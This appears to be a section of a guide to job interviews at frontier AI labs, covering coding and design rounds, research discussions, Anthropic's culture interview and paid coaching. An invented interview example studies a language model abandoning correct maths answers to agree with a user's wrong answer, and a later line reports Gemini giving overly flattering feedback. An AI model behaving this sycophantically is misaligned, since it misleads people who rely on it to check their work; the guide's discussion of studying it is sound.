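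Candidates should also practise with someone watching. North Carolina State University's *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills* describes a 2020 study in which researchers at the university and Microsoft gave 48 computer science students a programming problem to solve at a whiteboard. Half, chosen at random, explained their work to an interviewer as they solved it. The others worked alone in a room and didn't have to explain anything. The students who worked in front of an interviewer showed more stress and did less than half as well when their solutions were scored for accuracy and efficiency. All the women in that group failed and all the women in the private group passed, although the researchers say the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

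The press release's title overstates the result, since the experiment didn't measure how well the students would do a job. The two groups also differed both in whether they had an audience and in whether they had to talk while solving the problem. Talking takes effort even without an audience, so it may have caused some of the drop. Students at a whiteboard also can't run their code to find mistakes, as candidates at the labs can. The effect could well be smaller in a lab's interview, but a difference this large is a good reason to do some practice with other people.

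The experiment didn't test whether rehearsal helps, but it seems likely to, because candidates get used to having an audience and talking. A few sessions with a friend who interrupts and asks why probably help more than the same hours spent solving more problems in silence. The researchers recommended letting candidates work privately and explain afterwards. A candidate can get some of that benefit by asking for two minutes to think, then describing the plan before typing.

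### System design interviews

Software engineering candidates at both labs also report system design interviews. There is usually no code to run, so interviewers judge candidates on their questions, estimates and reasons. Hume says the work left for performance engineers at Anthropic increasingly consists of difficult debugging, systems design and checking that systems are correct, and that these skills are hard to test objectively in a short time. A good design interview resembles that work more than a coding puzzle does, though the result depends more on the interviewer's judgement.

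A service that answers questions with a language model is a natural exercise for a frontier lab. If it receives 600 requests per second and the average answer has 500 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), it has to generate 300,000 tokens per second. If one machine can produce 10,000 tokens per second, the service needs 30 machines at full capacity, or 43 at 70%. These figures are invented, and in an interview the candidate would have to ask for them or state a guess.

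The interviewer might then add that users must see the first word within a second. Machines are more efficient when they process requests in groups, but a group takes time to fill. If a machine waits for 32 requests and receives 20 per second, the first user waits about a second and a half for processing to start. The candidate could set a maximum wait of a tenth of a second, after which the machine processes the requests it has. Each group would then hold only two or three requests, so each machine would produce fewer tokens and the estimate of 43 machines would be too low. A candidate who points this out without being asked shows that they understand how the parts of the design affect each other.

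It helps to rehearse by drawing a first design within ten minutes and spending the rest of the hour adapting it to new conditions, such as ten times the traffic, a machine that fails halfway through an answer, or a customer who sends half of all the requests. Candidates who can give a number and a drawback for each choice will usually do better than those who list popular databases.

### Do coding interviews still tell employers anything?

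Some employers now doubt that live coding is worth testing. In *Hunger beats tenure* (October 2026), Felix Rieseberg wrote that he had stopped giving coding interviews as a hiring manager at Anthropic. He used to find them "a weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams, but no longer does. He says that Claude is now better than people at small coding challenges, and that his most effective colleagues succeed regardless of how good they are at such tests.

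Rieseberg's decision covers only his own team. In *A proposal*, Seldo (2026) notes that people often misreport it as company policy. Candidates for other teams at Anthropic will probably still face a coding round, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). Rieseberg hasn't settled on a replacement. For now, he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking.

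Claude's skill at an exercise doesn't by itself make the exercise useless for comparing people who do it without Claude. Rieseberg's observation about his colleagues is a stronger reason, because it is about whether the tests predict anything. But he gives no data, and he sees only the people who got hired, which could hide a real link, as with the MATS scores.

Seldo agrees that the coding interview is finished but distrusts "taste" and "hunger" as replacements, since nobody can say exactly what they mean. He cites 2022 research by Sackett and colleagues on how closely interview ratings track later job performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Structured interviews, which treat every candidate alike, scored 0.42, and unstructured ones 0.19. These figures cover interviews in general, but a manager who replaces a standard exercise with a personal impression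 of portfolios may likewise choose less well. Seldo proposes having candidates question an AI model that plays a customer, then use another model to build what the customer needs.

Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied to Rieseberg that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code themselves. TechSpot reports that she thinks she learns more about their coding skills this way. In Google's pilot, candidates for some junior and mid-level jobs on selected US teams may use Gemini, Google's own model, according to Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). They read, debug and improve existing code, and Shibu adds that interviewers also assess "AI fluency", which includes how well candidates write prompts.

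Canva's *Yes you can use AI in our interviews* explains that the design software company made a similar change because its engineers spend most of their time reading and revising code, which its old interviews didn't test. But tests of reading code may also soon stop distinguishing between candidates. The software company GitLab asks applicants to review a proposed code change, and its *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* says that AI assistants can now find 90–99% of the common problems. The group wants a new process that gives more weight to design judgement and to checking AI output.

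Candidates who are allowed to use AI still need to understand their solutions. In *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, Jenney (2026) describes hiring for an AI start-up that let candidates use any AI assistant. About 20% of candidates couldn't explain how their own solutions worked. One had a correct program but couldn't say what its first line did.

Formal tests remain common. In October 2026 the job site ZipRecruiter surveyed 1,500 employers, and 62.5% of those in the information sector required a skills test as part of the initial application. TechSpot, which took the figures from The Register, adds that about 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. Employers' use of these tests doesn't prove that they work, and frontier labs are a tiny part of the sector. Still, a candidate who stopped practising because of Rieseberg's post would be unprepared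 for most jobs.

The safest plan is to prepare for live coding without AI, as for the timed test, and add other preparation to that. Someone who can write and explain a program unaided can learn to work with an assistant fairly quickly. When candidates ask the recruiter about the AI rules, they can also ask which assistant each interview provides and whether the task starts from an empty file or existing code.

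If a team allows AI, a good way to rehearse is to download an unfamiliar open-source project, fix a reported bug with an AI assistant in under an hour, and then explain every changed line to someone else. For a candidate applying to a manager like Rieseberg, a small working prototype is worth spending a weekend on. He advises junior engineers to build it around one idea, because they often hide a few excellent ideas among many bad ones.

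## Research discussions and values interviews

Candidates for research roles take many of the same tests as engineers and then have to defend their own ideas. On Glassdoor, someone who interviewed for a research job at Anthropic lists rounds on coding and machine learning background, a research talk and the culture interview. The candidate says the company explained clearly before each round what to expect. An anonymous candidate in 1Point3Acres' *OpenAI Research Role* describes a three-hour research task followed by a 30-minute presentation. Senior engineers can face something similar, and Hello Interview's *Anthropic Software Engineer Interview Guides* tell candidates for staff-level jobs to prepare for a detailed discussion of a past project.

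Candidates can struggle in the machine learning background round even if they use the ideas every day. In *ML Job Interviews*, Sapora (2026) describes a job search that ended with a research scientist post at Google DeepMind. In one interview, she couldn't explain the difference between two forms of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, although she had dealt with both in two of her own papers. She recommends at least a month of regular study, mostly for the next scheduled interview. By the end, a candidate should be able to write a transformer and a simple training loop from scratch under time pressure. Sapora found debugging interviews the hardest to practise for because AI models couldn't reliably produce convincing bugs, so she suggests reviewing old code instead.

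### What a research discussion tests

The most useful public advice on the research discussion is in *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, by Yong, a machine learning researcher, and Joseph, who manages research programmes at Constellation, the non-profit behind the Astra fellowship. They warn that formats differ between teams, so it is worth asking the recruiter which kinds of question to expect.

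Some interviewers set an open problem that may have no correct answer, such as how to design a test that would detect a model deceiving its developers. A good response restates the problem, identifies what the candidate would need to know, proposes a concrete first step and admits what is uncertain. Reciting the right concepts without original thought makes for a weak response. Other interviewers ask what the candidate would work on if they joined, which tests research taste, the ability to pick promising questions. Yong and Joseph suggest preparing one or two directions to defend and reading the team's recent work, since interviewers may be checking how well the candidate's interests fit.

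Four questions cover most of what an interviewer can ask about a candidate's own project: why it was worth studying, what the result shows, what result would have proved the claim wrong, and what should come next. The third is the hardest to answer without preparation, and a candidate who can't answer it probably hasn't tested the claim.

In an invented example, a candidate wanted to know whether a language model changes correct answers to match a user's opinion, which would make it a poor checker of people's work. She took 200 maths questions that the model had answered correctly. When the user replied with a specific wrong answer, the model changed its answer on 60 questions (30%). When the user only asked it to check again, it changed its answer on 24 (12%). She concluded that the user's opinion accounted for the extra 18 percentage points, a claim that similar rates in the two conditions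 would have refuted.

The interviewer asks whether 200 questions are enough. The candidate defends the sample size. The standard error of the gap is about four points, so chance is very unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. She adds that more questions of the same kind wouldn't show whether the effect exists in other subjects or models.

The interviewer then points out that only one of the two replies contained a wrong answer, so the model may have switched because it was shown an alternative, not because of the user's opinion. The candidate rightly accepts this objection and proposes showing the model the same wrong answers, labelled as picked at random. If it still switched about 30% of the time, her explanation would be wrong, but if the rate fell to about 12%, her explanation would be much stronger.

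She defended one point and conceded the other, and she could give a reason for each. Yong and Joseph think interviewers are often assessing whether a candidate can tell good objections from bad ones on the spot. Conceding both points would have seemed agreeable but shown less understanding.

### Which evidence counts for safety roles

Advisers agree that applicants for safety jobs need to show past work. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey by 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. The 38 respondents, who run organisations in the field, strongly recommended publishing projects, blog posts and even comments. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, explains why in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*. He says hiring managers have little information and every applicant wants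 to look perfect, so they rely on evidence that is hard to fake. He considers public research the best credential.

MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, puts references first. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it concluded that employers learn more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who has, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Generic praise from professors counts for little. MATS benefits from this conclusion, since its fellowship supplies such references, but the reasoning is plausible because a paper with five authors doesn't show who did the work. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since a project with an experienced mentor can produce both a paper and a reference, and Nanda also values references from people the employer trusts.

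Nanda and Sapora disagree more sharply about how much a strong record helps once interviews begin. Nanda thinks that if the record is good enough, interviewers may only check for red flags and confirm that the candidate can code and run experiments. Sapora says more papers won't help at that point, because interviewers often don't look at the CV. She was applying for general research jobs at large companies, while Nanda is describing interpretability teams, where the interviewer may well know the applicant's work. Following Sapora is safer, because a candidate who prepares for a hard interview and gets an easy one loses only some time.

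Courses help less with getting hired for technical research than their popularity suggests. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), respondents mentioned courses from BlueDot, a training organisation, more than any other programme, including the Talos and MATS fellowships. But those who said a course or fellowship could give skilled people enough background to be hired made an exception for technical research roles. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* calls BlueDot's own free 30-hour course a strong signal of motivation, a claim that is partly advertising. More usefully, it reports that employers want people who can lead work independently and explain in their own terms why AI risk matters. Most of those employers have fewer than 50 staff, so a frontier lab may have different priorities.

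A candidate can start with an introductory course and then read the papers of the team they are applying to. Nanda warns against reading for months before writing any code. He suggests at most a month of full-time study for the basics, then two to four weeks of small projects lasting one to five days each, and only then longer projects. Early projects can extend an existing paper. Later ones should be chosen more carefully, because newcomers often pick topics that specialists have already abandoned.

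Candidates should show employers a project with a narrow question and a result that could have gone either way. Nanda thinks well of people who publish careful negative results and poorly of those who exaggerate positive ones, so a failed idea can still make a good portfolio piece. An older 80,000 Hours guide, *AI safety technical research*, suggests reproducing a published paper and putting the code online. It quotes a DeepMind team's rough test for research engineers, which was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. AI coding assistants have made that much easier, so a reproduction is now weaker evidence unless the candidate adds an experiment of their own and can explain the choices behind it.

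*How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of retraining and job hunting. The 80,000 Hours guide says exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but that building the skills can take several years. Fellowships are a common way in, but many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Anyone leaving a job to retrain should probably budget for at least a year.

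### Anthropic's culture interview

Every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview, according to *Scoop*, an August Axios story (Mills, 2026). Employees nominated by their colleagues conduct the interviews. The company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, a former employee told Axios. Interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

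One applicant also recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue, which fits the loose script. Two former employees said the stock question didn't use to be part of the interview, but posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it in 2025. One poster had told the interviewer that they wouldn't be happy, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. They thought the interviewer disliked this answer, but didn't say in the quoted post whether they got the job.

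The question is less hypothetical now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. In *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, Fore (2026) reports that the listing made hundreds of employees millionaires and that chief executive Dario Amodei wants new hires to care about more than money.

Failing this interview more or less ends a candidate's chances, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's reporting from May, as summarised by The Decoder. *万亿美元AI公司，面试时禁止使用AI* (2026) ("Trillion-dollar AI company bans AI in interviews"), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark on Huxiu, describes the interview as a veto. The interviewer can come from any department, so someone in marketing may turn down an engineer who passed every technical round. Kevin Landucci, a career coach in California, described interviewers asking about a past dilemma in stages, covering what the candidate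 thought at the time, what they did, and how they judge it now.

The same article describes a researcher who talked about immediate, specific risks, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The interviewer kept asking questions, interrupted whenever an answer stopped adding anything new, and apparently found these concerns superficial. The researcher didn't pass. Anthropic gives no feedback, so it's a guess that the choice of topic was the reason, and long answers may have hurt just as much. But that explanation fits a company founded on worries about much larger dangers. If a candidate never mentions those dangers, the interviewer can't tell whether they have thought about them.

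OpenAI says in its interview guide that it looks for "alignment with our mission and values", but doesn't explain how it judges this. Its trial of a mission interview began with non-technical teams, so researchers and engineers are more likely to be asked about mission and values in other conversations. University of Miami's *Get a job at xAI* (2026) describes xAI's interviews for engineers as almost entirely technical, with no separate round on values or ethics.

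### Do values interviews select for agreement?

These interviews may favour people who already agree with the company, or who can act as if they do. Palazzolo reports in *The Cult of Anthropic* that some researchers call the company's workforce "cultish", and names the interview as one possible cause.

Some evidence contradicts this. Landucci says the interview tests whether candidates dare to question Anthropic and how it pursues its mission, and that well-reasoned criticism counts strongly in their favour. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, also reports that Anthropic expects critical thinking about the company. This counters the charge that Anthropic wants flattery, but only partly counters the charge that it wants agreement, because a candidate can criticise how Anthropic responds to catastrophic risk while sharing its belief that the risk is serious. The rejected researcher may have questioned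 that belief, or only seemed to.

Labs can fairly ask candidates for some agreement. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring* says that one interpretability role suits people who expect to broadly agree with the team's leads, who choose the projects. Someone who thought those projects pointless would do them badly. The same demand is harder to justify for an engineer whose work doesn't depend on any particular forecast about AI.

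Rehearsal is a harder problem. Layered questions make an invented story hard to sustain, but clients can rehearse criticism too once coaches tell them it earns points. The State of AI attributes nearly all of the advantage of structured interviews to standardisation, such as identical questions, a fixed rating scale and, where possible, more than one rater. An interview with optional questions and one person holding a veto loses much of that advantage, although an interviewer from another department at least has no vacancy to fill.

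The GeekPark article cites Anthropic's two-year staff retention rate of 80%, the highest among its peers according to the investment firm SignalFire. The company may be choosing people who fit, but employees also had a strong financial reason to stay while their shares were rising in value, so the figure is weak evidence that the interview selects for fit.

### Preparing honest answers

Honest preparation mostly means remembering things accurately and deciding what one thinks. For the moral quandary, it helps to write down two or three real cases, including what the candidate knew at the time, the other options and the downsides of the decision. Landucci recommends choosing a dilemma serious enough to make someone hesitate, such as a disputed decision about user data, and showing real discomfort. If the case was hard, the candidate won't need to act uncomfortable. Candidates can use a case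 that involved a bad decision if they can say what they would do now. They should leave out names and confidential details from a former employer.

Candidates should be able to say which AI risk concerns them most, how it might come about and what evidence would change their mind. Someone who cares most about present harms should say so and explain why those come before the larger risks that Anthropic emphasises. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said she likes to ask what unusual beliefs a candidate holds and when they stuck to one in an uncomfortable situation. A sincere minority view, supported by reasons, is a good answer.

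Writing out the reasons for and against joining is useful whatever the interviewer asks. 80,000 Hours, which recommends safety work, warns that a job at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm. A candidate might think that safety researchers need access to the strongest models, but also worry that their work will help the company compete and so speed up a dangerous race. Explaining both views is more convincing than praising the company. The exercise also leads to good questions for the interviewer, and Anthropic says it wants a two-way conversation.

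The stock question is easier to answer if the candidate separates how they would feel about losing the money from whether the company should still stop. Losing a large sum would upset almost anyone, and it is honest to say so. Whether the company should stop can depend on how strong the evidence of danger was. Candidates can also work out beforehand whether they could live on the salary alone. Someone who would take the job only for the shares may be happier elsewhere.

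### Paid coaching and free substitutes

Coaching has become expensive. Applicants who pay for it spend an average of $4,600, according to The Decoder, which reports that current OpenAI and Anthropic employees run the sessions anonymously. Independent coaches such as Landucci and Sundeep Teki also sell coaching, as does the mock-interview company interviewing.io. Its founder, Aline Lerner, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it leads to a salary $200,000 higher.

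By her figures, $4,600 of coaching pays for itself within a year, before tax, if it raises the chance of getting the job by 2.3 percentage points. None of these sellers backs its claims by comparing similar candidates with and without coaching, so the claims don't show that it does. Someone who was going to pass anyway, or had no realistic chance, gets nothing for the money. Mills also reports that Anthropic's first offer is final, so coaching in salary negotiation is of little use there.

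A good coach can provide a stranger's reactions, recent knowledge of the format and blunt feedback on rambling answers, but not a research record, a colleague's reference or a sincere opinion about AI risk. Buyers also can't easily check whether an anonymous coach has ever conducted the interview they are preparing for.

Much of this is free. Recruiters will often explain how to prepare. Yong and Joseph suggest asking researchers at the company for 15 minutes of their time, since people are more willing to help someone who already has an interview. 80,000 Hours offers free one-to-one career advice, and Hello Interview publishes free written guides alongside its paid service.

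For mock interviews, Sapora pasted each job description into an AI model and asked it to interview her. The questions overlapped surprisingly often with the real ones, though she found Gemini's feedback too flattering. Yong and Joseph prefer human interviewers, who behave very differently from AI. It makes sense to use AI first to find gaps in knowledge, then give a ten-minute research talk to two colleagues and ask them to attack its weakest claim. For the culture interview, a friend who hasn't heard the candidate's story can ask why at every step. A candidate who knows nobody who can help might reasonably pay for one session with a named coach, then decide whether a second is worthwhile.
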